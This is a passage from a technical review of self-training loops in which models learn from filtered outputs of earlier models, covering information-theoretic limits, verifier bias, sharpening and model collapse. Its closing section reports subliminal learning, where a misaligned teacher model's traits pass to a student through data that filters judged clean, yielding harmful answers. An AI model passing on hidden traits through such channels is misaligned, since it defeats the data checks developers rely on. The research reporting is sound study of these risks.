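$M_{k+1}$ now depends on $M_{k-1}$ by two routes, through the text that $M_k$ writes and through the filter's verdicts. Single models therefore no longer form a chain in which each depends only on the last, but pairs of neighbouring models do. The pair $(M_{k-1}, M_k)$ contains everything about $X$ that the loop can use to make $M_{k+1}$, so the data processing inequality gives

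$$I(X; M_k, M_{k+1}) \le I(X; M_{k-1}, M_k) \le \cdots \le I(X; M_0, M_1) = I(X; M_0) \le I(X; D).$$

The equality holds because $M_1$ depends only on $M_0$ and chance. If the filter is a model from ten generations back, the only change is that the list grows from two models to eleven.

The result for pairs allows $M_{k+1}$ to carry more information about $X$ than $M_k$, which is impossible in a chain of single models. This can happen if the filter restores something that $M_k$ had lost, but $M_{k+1}$ can never carry more information about $X$ than $M_0$.

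Three papers from 2026 give versions of this argument under different assumptions. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, assume that nothing except the current model and chance enters a round, which excludes an older filter. They then derive $I(X;M_{k+1}) \le I(X;M_k)$. If some other signal $S$ does enter, their bound becomes

$$I(X;M_{k+1}) \le I(X;M_k) + I(X;S\mid M_k),$$

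and they count a frozen judge as such a signal. A frozen copy of $M_0$ might therefore look like a way out of the closed loop. But in that case the right-hand side equals $I(X;M_k,M_0)$, which is just $I(X;M_0)$, because $M_k$ descends from $M_0$. The judge is external to the current model without being external to the lineage.

Li and colleagues also argue that finite samples and imperfect training cause some information to be lost in practice, so performance degrades. The theorem doesn't establish that losing information degrades performance, since information about a source and performance on a task are different quantities.

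*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* makes weaker assumptions. It allows any procedure that uses only the data, fixed background information and independent randomness, so its upper bound applies to filters from any model generation. It also shows that a successor trained to minimise its prediction error on its predecessor's output can at best match the predecessor exactly. Any other change comes from errors or from the filter, and only a filter can be expected to favour better answers.

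*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) applies the argument to copies of one model that debate a claim without retraining. Here the source is the evidence for the claim, and the theorem assumes that the copies share the same weights and that each round depends only on the one before. In one debate format, the copies kept 88 percent of the accuracy they had without debate, but a score for how well the evidence supported their stated reasons fell by 43 percent. A protocol that sent them back to the evidence recovered 98 percent of the original score. In a closed loop, the copies can evidently still reach correct verdicts while giving reasons that the evidence supports less well.

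### What an older filter can restore

$M_k$ learned about $M_{k-1}$ from a finite batch, but $M_{k-1}$ still contains the exact probabilities from which that batch was sampled. If $M_{k-1}$ gives a rare form a probability of 0.001 and the form turns up three times among 1,000 items, $M_k$ then produces it three times as often as $M_{k-1}$ does. If the developer can read the probabilities under both models, the rule for checking proportions against a reference also works with $M_{k-1}$ as the reference. The filter removes the surplus by accepting items in proportion to $p_{k-1}(x)/p_k(x)$. This undoes the latest round of sampling error, but it can't recover forms that were absent from the earlier batch, and the new batch adds sampling error of its own.

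A cruder filter would accept each item in proportion to $p_{k-1}(x)$, the probability the older model assigns to it. Then $p_{k+1}$ is proportional to $p_k\,p_{k-1}$. Starting from two identical models with distribution $p$, the next models have distributions proportional to $p^2$, $p^3$, $p^5$ and $p^8$, where the exponents are Fibonacci numbers. Two styles that start at 60 and 40 percent reach 96 and 4 percent after four filtered rounds. This filter reduces variety quickly even though it uses a model closer to the source.

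Even a well-behaved older filter has limits, which an artificial example makes visible. Let $x_k$ be the average sentence length in the output of model $k$, and suppose that filtering moves the next model part of the way back towards the older one:

$$x_{k+1} = r\,x_k + (1-r)\,x_{k-1}, \qquad 0<r<1.$$

This rule is an illustration, with no noise for now, and nobody has derived it from real models. Adding $(1-r)x_k$ to both sides gives

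$$x_{k+1} + (1-r)\,x_k = x_k + (1-r)\,x_{k-1},$$

so this combination of neighbouring values never changes. The difference between neighbours, meanwhile, shrinks by a factor of $1-r$ each round and alternates in sign. The lineage therefore settles at

$$x_\infty = \frac{x_1 + (1-r)\,x_0}{2-r},$$

a weighted average of the first two models. If the original texts averaged 20 words per sentence, the first two models 19 and 16, and $r$ is 0.5, the sequence continues 17.5, 16.75, 17.125 and converges to 17. The true value appears nowhere in the formula. The lineage would settle at 17 just the same if the originals had averaged 40.

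By contrast, mixing in the true distribution, even in shrinking amounts, can drive the error to zero. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* works out a case where the true distribution makes up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on. After $t$ updates, the error is $1/(t+1)$ of its initial size.

If each generation also adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$ to the older-filter rule, the combination that used to stay constant takes a random step each time, and $x_k$ drifts without limit. In the long run, its variance grows by $\sigma^2/(2-r)^2$ per generation, compared with $\sigma^2$ when each model simply copies the last. With $r=0.5$, the lineage therefore takes 2.25 times as many generations to drift as far. If the noise comes from sampling and the batch size is fixed, a filter that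 rejects more than 56 percent of the items raises $\sigma^2$ enough to outweigh this gain.

Using the first model, $M_0$, as the filter for every generation helps more than using the previous model. Each generation is then $x_{k+1} = r x_k + (1-r)x_0$ plus noise, so the lineage stays near $x_0$ indefinitely, with a variance of $\sigma^2/(1-r^2)$, or $1.33\sigma^2$ when $r$ is 0.5. However, $M_0$'s own error of one word per sentence becomes permanent.

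A judge that changes along with the lineage provides no such anchor. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that they repeatedly trained on its own verdicts, without any outside criteria. It accepted fewer answers after each round until it rejected nearly everything. The answers under review stayed the same, so their quality can't explain the drift. Li and colleagues mention this result only in passing, from ongoing work.

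### Skill can grow when information about the source cannot

None of this prevents a closed loop from making a model more capable. Mutual information measures knowledge of things that could have been different. The answer to 17 × 23 could only have been 391, so its mutual information with any model is zero, both before and after the model learns to multiply. An inequality that limits mutual information therefore doesn't limit how well a model can learn arithmetic.

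In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to classical information theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited time to compute. They propose a measure for learners with limited computing time, based on the shortest description of the data that such a learner can use. This description consists of a model plus whatever the model fails to predict. The length of the model part is the data's epiplexity, and the rest is what looks random to that learner.

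Epiplexity can increase through computation alone. The rules of Conway's Game of Life fit in a few lines and switch the cells of a grid on and off according to their neighbours. Running them produces shapes that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited time could simulate every cell and wouldn't need a theory of these shapes, but a learner with limited time can gain a lot from one. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee the structure is useful for any particular task.

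All this is consistent with the data processing inequality. For example, if a list of 1,024 positions has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, the complete list always contains 10 bits about where the 1 is. Someone who has inspected half of the positions has on average 5.5 of those bits, and will eventually get all 10 by continuing to search.

So a closed loop can derive further consequences of what the first model contained, such as a proof from known axioms. But however much computation it uses, it can't recover what share of a lost archive consisted of three-digit sums unless the surviving models still determine that share.

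In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define sharpening as training a model towards the answers that it scores highest itself. Filtering is one way to do this. In their main theory, the score is the probability that the model gives to the complete answer. This is easy to compute for a finished answer, but finding the most probable answer can be intractable because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

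Suppose a model begins its answer with word A 60 percent of the time and with word B 40 percent of the time. After A, it chooses evenly among three continuations, while after B there is only one. Taking the likelier word at each step produces an answer with a probability of 20 percent, although the answer that starts with B has a probability of 40 percent. Suppose the next model is instead trained on the most probable of five sampled answers. The B answer appears at least once among the five 92 percent of the time, so the next model gives it 92 percent of the time instead of 40. This training adds no new information, but it makes the model far more accurate if the B answer is correct and almost always wrong if it isn't.

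Sharpening of this kind requires good answers to be probable enough to appear among the samples, a condition Huang and colleagues call coverage. They tested sharpening with seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 answers per question and keeping the most probable one. This often beat choosing the most likely word at each step. Training on the selected answers also improved the models in a smaller set of tests.

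Whether a model judges well enough for its filter to help is something that researchers can measure. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap for this purpose. If $J(f)$ is the average score of generator $f$, and $f_g$ is the distribution of its answers after model $g$ has filtered them, then

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

If a generator is right 60 percent of the time and a filter accepts 80 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, then $0.48/(0.48+0.12) = 80$ percent of the kept answers are right. The gap between the kept answers' accuracy and the generator's is 20 points. A filter that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a gap of zero, no matter how strict it is.

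Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question on two mathematics benchmarks. With nearly every verification method, small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B gained nothing from filtering their own answers, even though they got a fair number of questions right. With some methods, the gain from filtering, measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model judged another's answers, the gain was larger with stronger judges and smaller with stronger generators.

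That last result counts against using the previous model to filter for skill, because if the loop works, each generation becomes more capable than the model judging it. The inference is indirect, since Song and colleagues compared separately trained models rather than generations of one lineage, but I expect an older model to be more useful for recovering what its successors have lost than for improving them further. Even when models judged their own output, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on model size, and the answers became less diverse.

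### Models that choose their own training answers

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested a single round of such training on Qwen3 models of three sizes. They supplied tens of thousands of mathematics, science and programming questions without answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and checked every solution in three ways. In the first check, it guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real question. In the second, it looked for factual or logical errors, and in the third, it judged overall correctness. It ran each check five times, rejected any solution that failed even once, and then trained on the rest.

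| Parameters | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +3.2 points | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| 4 billion | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| 8 billion | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

These are average gains over two tests per subject. The larger figures in the paper's abstract, such as 16.7 points for mathematics, add the two gains together. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on unfiltered solutions made it worse at programming. Filtering with a single question about correctness, asked equally often, gave a gain of 4.9 points in mathematics instead of 8.4.

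Lee and Liang also applied the full set of checks at test time, without retraining. The 4-billion-parameter model then scored 68.0 percent on a 2026 mathematics competition, up from 59.3, but needed as many as 168 calls per problem. After training, it scored 69.3 percent with one call. As sharpening predicts, training mostly enabled the model to do in one call what it could already do with many. However, Lee and Liang chose which training checkpoint to keep by testing on problems with known answers, so the loop was not perfectly closed.

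Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, asked how close this kind of training comes to training with true answers. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. For training, the model wrote eight answers per puzzle, judged each one 16 times, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

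| Self-verified rounds | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 78.0% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 77.4% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 78.8% |

The second column rises while the third hardly moves. The model got better at giving answers it could already find, but the number of puzzles it could solve at all stayed about the same. The gains also ran out quickly. The third-round figure comes from the best of four settings for how much agreement the filter required among verdicts, and the other three settings left the model worse than it was after two rounds.

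One round with true answers raised the original model's accuracy to 46.6 percent, higher than it reached after three rounds using its own verdicts. When a round with true answers followed one self-verified round, accuracy reached 53.2 percent. The model still had plenty of room to improve, but filtering with its own verdicts could not produce those gains.

Model size made a large difference. Gemma 3 1B gained at most 0.6 points. A 12-billion-parameter version that revised its answers in response to its own criticism rose from 47.5 to 52.8 percent, almost matching the 53.6 percent it reached after one round with true answers. This comparison somewhat favors self-verification, because the version with true answers did not use revision, which is a more elaborate procedure. In a sample of 100 puzzles, one revision step corrected 27 of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers but also made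 12 right answers wrong.

The gains were smaller after training on a broad set of reasoning problems, many of them without automatically checkable answers. Gemma 3 4B improved by 1.6 points on a set of competition mathematics problems and by 2.9 on word problems with tables, but did not improve on school arithmetic. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model can't reliably tell a sound open-ended argument from a plausible but flawed one, though they could not separate this from the effect of using different training questions.

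Three rounds are too few to show what happens later. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a self-training loop run for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. One part of the system posed mathematics questions, another answered each one several times, and the system treated the most common answer as correct. Accuracy on a separate test peaked at 43.0 percent in round 4 and fell to 28.9 percent by round 15. Over the same period, the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight tries dropped from 75.4 to 55.6 percent, and the number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell by almost half. Performance under five other self-training methods also rose, levelled off and declined.

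The two studies use different methods, so their results don't form a single curve. But the results fit an account in which the model first concentrates on answers it can already reach and then, if the loop continues, starts to lose some of them.

Wang and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no answer key. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's text and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. They call this difference learnable information gain. It reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. Stopping the six methods once it had stayed low for two rounds raised their average final accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3 percent. But the measure compares each round only with the one before, so it can't be used to tell whether the new material is true or related to the original data.

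### Errors that the generator and the filter share

A filter removes a type of error only if it accepts that error less often than correct answers. Suppose that 60 percent of a model's answers are right, 30 percent contain slips that the filter usually catches, and 10 percent come from a misconception that the filter shares. The filter accepts 90 percent of the right answers, 10 percent of the slips and 90 percent of the misconceptions. Over repeated rounds, the slips disappear, accuracy rises to 86 percent, and the misconceptions grow from 10 to 14 percent of all answers. Accuracy stops rising there because the filter accepts right answers and misconceptions equally often, which keeps their ratio at six to one.

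If the filter accepts the misconception 95 percent of the time, slightly more often than the truth, accuracy peaks at 84 percent after two rounds and falls to 73 percent after 15. The share of answers the filter accepts rises throughout, so the loop appears to improve steadily by its own statistics. Wang's curves rise and fall similarly, but that study does not establish that shared errors are the cause.

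Asking the filter again helps only with errors of judgement that vary from one attempt to the next. If the filter wrongly approves a slip with probability 0.1, independently each time, requiring five unanimous approvals lets through one slip in 100,000. But a misconception that the filter approves every time passes all five checks, so agreement between verdicts is evidence of a stable opinion, which may still be wrong. Qi and colleagues compared single verdicts from Gemma 3 4B with the majority of three on 60 knights-and-knaves answers. With four different prompts, the majority's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the single verdict's, at between 55 and 60 percent. In their larger tests, discarding answers on which the verdicts disagreed did improve accuracy, so part of the error was random.

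Training can also improve the judge. In another test by Qi and colleagues, with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, Gemma 3 4B at first accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones. After one self-verified round, it accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Errors like those nine can still enter the next training set because the model accepts them.

Chen and colleagues describe a related problem with local correction when models revise drafts. In their study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. It corrected mistakes in meaning less consistently, and it moved the drafts towards the reviser's own way of writing.

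When the previous model, $M_{k-1}$, is the filter, it has a reasonable chance of rejecting mistakes that first appeared when $M_k$ was trained, because it does not share them. But $M_k$ learned its older mistakes from the output of $M_{k-1}$, which treats them as correct answers.

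## What changes when the check comes from outside the loop?

A verifier that learned from something other than the lineage can reject mistakes that every model in the lineage shares. Its verdicts can also add information that no earlier model had. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and if the verifier accepts one item in ten, the average is at most 0.47 bits per verdict. This information comes from the verifier's own knowledge, which may differ from the original data.

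### Retraining moves the model towards the verifier

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out where such a loop ends. In the simplest case, the model learns only one number. Suppose sentence lengths in the original texts follow a bell curve with an average of 20 words and a standard deviation of 4. The first model was trained on only a few of these sentences, and its average is 17. An outside verifier accepts any sentence of 16 to 28 words, a range with a midpoint of 22. The next model takes the average length of the accepted sentences as its own average and keeps the standard deviation at 4.

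With very large batches, the new average is the mean of a bell curve cut off at the two limits. If $m_k$ is the current average, $\ell$ and $u$ are the limits and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, then

$$m_{k+1} = m_k + \sigma\,\frac{\phi(\alpha)-\phi(\beta)}{\Phi(\beta)-\Phi(\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ell-m_k}{\sigma},\quad \beta = \frac{u-m_k}{\sigma},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a point. While the average is below 22, the lower limit cuts off more of the curve than the upper one does, so the average rises.

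| Round | Average length | Distance from the true average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 21.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| Limit | 22 | 2 |

Each round shrinks the distance to 22 to at most 0.55 of its previous value. A rule that always brings any two values closer together by at least some fixed factor is called a contraction, and it has exactly one resting point, which here is the midpoint of the accepted range. The formula does not use the true average, so the loop would also end at 22 if the original sentences had averaged 18 or 25 words.

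The full model in the paper is a linear regression. Each item is a list of $p$ input numbers $x$ with an output $y = x^\top\theta^\star + \text{noise}$, and the task is to estimate $\theta^\star$. The verifier has its own estimate $\theta_c$ and accepts an item if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c .$$

The radius $r$ sets how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Yi and colleagues assume that the truth lies within distance $r$ of $\theta_c$ and that the developer sees only the verdicts. They choose the inputs along $p$ perpendicular directions, so each coordinate of the estimate follows a recursion like the one for sentence length. One round then has the form $\hat\theta^{k+1} = T(\hat\theta^k) + \text{noise}$, where $T$ is a contraction. Without a filter, $T$ would leave the estimate unchanged and the noise would accumulate.

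Their Theorem 4.1 gives the result over many rounds. Let $d_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model's estimate after $k$ rounds and the verifier's estimate $\theta_c$. Then for some constant $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

$$d_k \le \rho^{2k} d_0 + \sigma^2 p \left(\frac{\rho}{n_{k-1}} + \frac{\rho^3}{n_{k-2}} + \cdots + \frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_0}\right),$$

where $n_j$ is the number of accepted items per direction in round $j$. The first term is what remains of the starting distance from the verifier's estimate. The second is sampling noise, in which older rounds count for less. If the batches grow without limit, both terms go to zero and the model ends exactly at $\theta_c$.

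Even a fixed batch size is enough to stop drift. With 100 accepted sentences per round, the bound puts the long-run average within about 0.36 words of 22. An unfiltered loop with the same batch size would typically be 4 words off after 100 rounds, and its error would keep growing. A frozen copy of the first model also stops drift, but it makes the first model's errors permanent.

The pull that stops drift also removes the influence of the starting data. With large batches, lineages that start at 17 and 27 words are both within about 0.01 words of 22 after ten rounds.

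The accepted range must have both a minimum and a maximum. If the verifier rejected only sentences under 16 words, the average length would rise without limit, though more slowly each round. Yi and colleagues prove this for any one-sided filter of this kind.

### Early gains and the final error

In the table, the first round cuts the error from 3 words to 0.5, and the later rounds raise it to 2. Yi and colleagues separate the two effects of filtering, which reduces the error from the first model's small sample but adds the verifier's bias.

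Their formula for a single round shows how much real data the first model needs before filtering makes it worse on average. A first model trained on $n_0$ real sentences has an expected squared error of $16/n_0$. One filtered round with a very large batch cuts this to about 30 percent of its original value but adds a bias of 0.9 words, even if the first model were exactly right. The round therefore reduces the error on average only if $n_0$ is below about 13. In the long run the error is 2 words whatever $n_0$ was, the same as expected from a sample of four real sentences. So if the first model had seen ten, the first round would probably help, but the loop as a whole would do harm.

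A stricter verifier speeds up convergence without changing the end point. If the accepted range were 20 to 24 words, the remaining distance to 22 would shrink by at least 92 percent per round, but the verifier would reject 81 percent of the first batch instead of 40 percent.

Only a verifier centred on the truth gives a full and lasting improvement, and even that takes several rounds. With an accepted range of 14 to 26 words, which is centred on 20, one round moves the average only from 17 to 18.4, even with unlimited data. In simulations with eight coordinates and 60 rounds, a biased verifier pulled the estimate to its own centre, while an unbiased one kept the estimate more accurate than any unfiltered loop did.

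### How much of the original data came back through the verifier

Yi and colleagues then tested an image model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The model was a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and generates new ones from the compressed form. It started with 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a second network scored the generated digits for realism, and the next model trained on the top 10 percent for each digit. Ranking each digit separately kept the easy ones from crowding out the rest.

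FID compares the statistical features of generated and real images, and a lower score means they are more alike. The best filtered lineage reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained directly on 60,000 real images. Lineages without a filter became much worse.

But the verifier had been trained on 60,000 real images, nearly all of them absent from the first model's training data, so the lineage had indirect access to the same archive as the model it was compared with. When the verifier was trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped earlier or turned into losses. When the first model was trained on all 60,000, filtering no longer improved FID, though it still prevented the collapse. The experiment is good evidence that a verifier's verdicts can transfer information from a large archive, but it does not show that 500 images are nearly as good as 60,000.

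Results were worse on a second measure, a loss based on how well the model accounts for unseen real digits. In separate runs of 50 rounds, this loss improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened to about 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images. Lineages that added 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round all ended at about the same value, as expected if the verifier sets the limit. Yi and colleagues suspect that their verifier rewarded sharp digits and rejected too many of those that were harder to generate.

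The language test by Yi and colleagues had an even more direct link to the original data. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on an eighth of XSUM, a set of news articles with human-written summaries. In each round, the model summarised the whole training collection, and the filter kept the eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Scores on test articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while models retrained on unfiltered summaries stayed near the starting score. The gain was small, since the score axis in the plot on their 2026 conference poster runs only from 0.145 to 0.165.

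This filter used the original message, as the repairer with a copy of the code word did. A developer who has the human summaries could also train on them directly. The test supports the claim that outside information can keep a loop from stagnating, but it doesn't show how well a verifier would do without the reference summaries. The theory also assumes that the verifier never changes, a limitation listed on the poster.

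### How good an imperfect verifier has to be

In the sentence example, any bias in the verifier ends up in the model. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found a setting where an imperfect verifier can still lead to a perfect result. They studied one round of training on questions with two possible answers. The generator is wrong with probability $p$, and the verifier keeps right answers at rate $a_+$ and wrong ones at rate $a_-$. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept answers becomes perfectly accurate if

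$$p < p^\star = \frac{1}{1+a_-/a_+}$$

and perfectly wrong if $p$ is above this threshold.

The condition is that right answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering. If a verifier keeps 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, the threshold is a generator error rate of 0.75. When the generator is wrong 70 percent of the time, 27 right answers and 21 wrong ones remain out of every 100, and the classifier learns the truth. When it is wrong 80 percent of the time, 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones remain, and the classifier learns the opposite.

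The two theories differ because a majority vote can settle a choice between two answers but not the value of an average. Code words survive copying better than word frequencies for the same reason. Yi and colleagues also object that the threshold theory treats the generator's errors as random noise on the labels, when real errors depend on the question.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer that computes the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task where a program can check every answer. The model's first choice was within 1 percent of the truth for 20 percent of matrices. When the model generated 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60 percent of matrices, but the candidate it ranked highest was that accurate for only 19 percent.

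A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the generator, which had trained on 200,000 true ones. With an exact check, accuracy nearly doubled. The team weakened the check by letting some wrong answers through at random. With 10 million examples, the new model beat the generator until the check let through roughly half of the wrong answers.

An outside verifier can also be useless. In a summarisation test with Llama-2, Feng's group used the stronger Llama-3 as a filter, and the result was about as good as selecting summaries at random. A verifier's usefulness depends on how well it separates the particular generator's good output from its bad output, and a model that is better at the task won't necessarily do this well.

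Llama-2 did better when it selected from its own summaries, even though no outside judge checked them. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to new material, since the selection drew on articles from the whole training collection and the generator had trained on only an eighth of them. The result doesn't contradict the closed-loop argument, because the prompts brought new articles into the loop.

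### Correcting items, and training a filter to contract

An earlier proposal was to correct generated items instead of rejecting them. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, considered a loop that trains on the original data plus corrected output in every round. Their ideal corrector turns the model's distribution $p_\theta$ into

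$$\frac{p_\theta + \gamma\,p_{\theta^\star}}{1+\gamma},$$

where $p_{\theta^\star}$ is the best model of the real data that the architecture allows and $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction. At $\gamma = 1$, half of each corrected batch effectively comes from that best model. Under their assumptions, correction divides the factor by which old errors persist from round to round by $1+\gamma$, so strength 1 halves it.

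This corrector already contains the information the loop is meant to preserve, and the proof is close to the one for fresh data. In their main experiment, they instead trained a model of human movement for 50 generations and passed its output through a physics simulator, which replaced impossible motions with possible ones. This correction is local because the simulator can check whether a jump obeys gravity, but not how often people in the original recordings jumped. The corrected lineage remained stable, while the uncorrected one produced motions that no longer matched their prompts or obeyed the laws of physics.

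Gillman and colleagues report success with synthetic data at "100 percent", meaning they kept all the real data and added an equal amount of synthetic data. The original recordings could therefore have preserved the proportions while the simulator preserved the physics. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires less synthetic data than real data.

In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to build the contraction into the filter. They trained a small network to weight each generated point, and penalised it whenever the weighted estimate failed to move closer to a reference estimate by a set amount. They prove that if the filter achieves this contraction everywhere and sampling noise shrinks to zero, the model's error also goes to zero. In simulations with normal distributions in up to 25 dimensions, the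 filtered estimates moved towards the true values, while the unfiltered ones drifted away.

According to the paper's abstract, this holds for constant sample sizes. But shrinking the noise to zero normally requires growing samples, and the experiments used growing samples too. The method removes only the need for sample sizes to grow faster than the number of generations.

The filter also had to learn which direction to pull in, and it learned this from labels based on the true mean. Han and colleagues labelled the 70 percent of training points closest to that mean as good. They acknowledge that the method depends on a good reference estimate. A developer can train a filter to contract, but the labels determine what it contracts towards.

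### Self-made evidence against outside evidence

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* directly compares closed and open loops. A learner had to identify which of 11,250 possible rules generated a string of zeros and ones. The experiment used 48 of these rules as targets. The learner saw the first eight bits, then added one more bit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the learner's current best rule supplied the new bit. In the two open loops, the true rule supplied it, either at a random position or at the position where the learner's leading candidates disagreed most.

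| Source of new bits | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Rules identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own best rule | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True bit, random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| True bit, most disputed position | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. In all three loops, the learner's rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so this agreement couldn't be used to tell which loop was learning.

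The results fit a count of bits. Identifying one rule among 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits, and the learner started with eight. The loop that queried disputed positions needed five more rounds on average, which brings the total to about 13 bits. The closed loop gained no bits beyond the original eight.

This verifier supplied the true bit instead of only accepting or rejecting an answer. For a single bit, this makes no difference, because rejecting a 0 reveals that the answer is 1, but rejecting a paragraph reveals much less about what the right paragraph would be. The learner also searched a list of small programs and forgot nothing, so the experiment leaves out drift and training error.

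The paper uses this result in a wider argument that retraining language models on their own output will not lead to runaway self-improvement without "symbolic model synthesis", the construction and testing of explicit rules or programs. The experiment cannot support the claim that symbolic model synthesis is necessary, because all three loops searched explicit programs. The loops differed only in where the new bits came from and which ones the learner asked for.

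### What an exact checker secures

For some tasks the verifier can be exact. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, and a test suite accepts a program only if it produces the required outputs. These checkers apply no preferences that successive models could drift towards, and an invalid proof will fail however many generations of retraining have passed. They guarantee only the properties they check, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and a valid proof can prove the wrong statement if someone formalised the problem badly.

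A checker can recognise a solution only if the model produces it. If the model finds a solution once in 10,000 tries on average, the chance of it appearing at least once is 0.3 percent in 32 tries and 95 percent in 30,000.

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, show that even poor outside answers can fill this gap when the check is exact. In each round of their loop, the model answers every question several times, and the checker keeps the right answers. Questions without a right answer go to an outside source, which needs to be right on only a fraction $\beta$ of them. Its answers enter the training data unchecked, with a total weight $w$. If the model learns its training data exactly, then with high probability it answers all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ correctly after

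$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta} + \frac{2w}{\beta\varepsilon} + 1$$

rounds, provided it makes enough attempts per question.

Suppose the outside source is right one time in ten and the goal is 99 percent accuracy. With $w = 0.01$, this takes 74 rounds, and for 1,000 questions the model needs about 155 attempts at each. The loop works because the model learns to imitate the outside answers, good and bad. When it later reproduces a good one, the checker accepts it, and that answer's weight in the training data grows from then on. The loop needs both the outside answers and the checker. Without a correct outside answer, a model that always gets a question wrong cannot learn the right answer.

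Amin and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 374 Python problems with test suites. The last column is for new problems.

| Training | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 32 tries | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 22.7% | 69.8% | 27.4% |
| Five rounds, no filter | 22.7% | 39.6% | 19.4% |
| Five rounds, filtered by tests | 62.6% | 69.0% | 32.0% |
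| Five rounds, filtered, with added answers | 69.0% | 84.0% | 32.8% |

In the unfiltered loop, average accuracy did not change but many of the rarer right answers disappeared, as expected from drift. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy also fell, so drift was not the only cause. Filtering by tests nearly tripled accuracy on a single try, while the share of problems the model could solve at all stayed at about 69 percent. On the mathematics problems, the same kind of filter raised the share solved at least once in eight tries from 62.6 to 72.8 percent.

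The added answers raised coverage on the Python problems to 84 percent, but scores on new problems hardly changed. The answers came from the original pretrained Gemma model, a less distant source than the theory suggests. This "outside" source used a fixed budget of nearly 12,000 attempts on the problems that the current model had failed, and in the version shown here it supplied every correct answer it found. The test suites were therefore the only part of the loop that Gemma had not produced, and much of the gain came from searching harder where the lineage was weak.

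Even the 32-try column measures only the share of problems the model solves, not how varied its solutions are. A model that had kept only one correct program for each problem would score 100 percent.

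## Do traits that a filter cannot see fade over generations?

A test suite rejects programs that give wrong answers, but a model can have traits that leave no visible sign in any single program. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that such traits can still pass from one model to the next, an effect they call subliminal learning. Their main study of it appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. A "student" model trains on the output of a "teacher" model and picks up a trait of the teacher, such as a fondness for owls, even though the training data never mention it.

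In their best-known experiment, researchers told a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the properly formatted lists and used them to train a "student", a copy of GPT-4.1 without the instruction. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the teacher had no favourite. Students also picked up the preference from computer code. When the teacher was a misaligned model, its students produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

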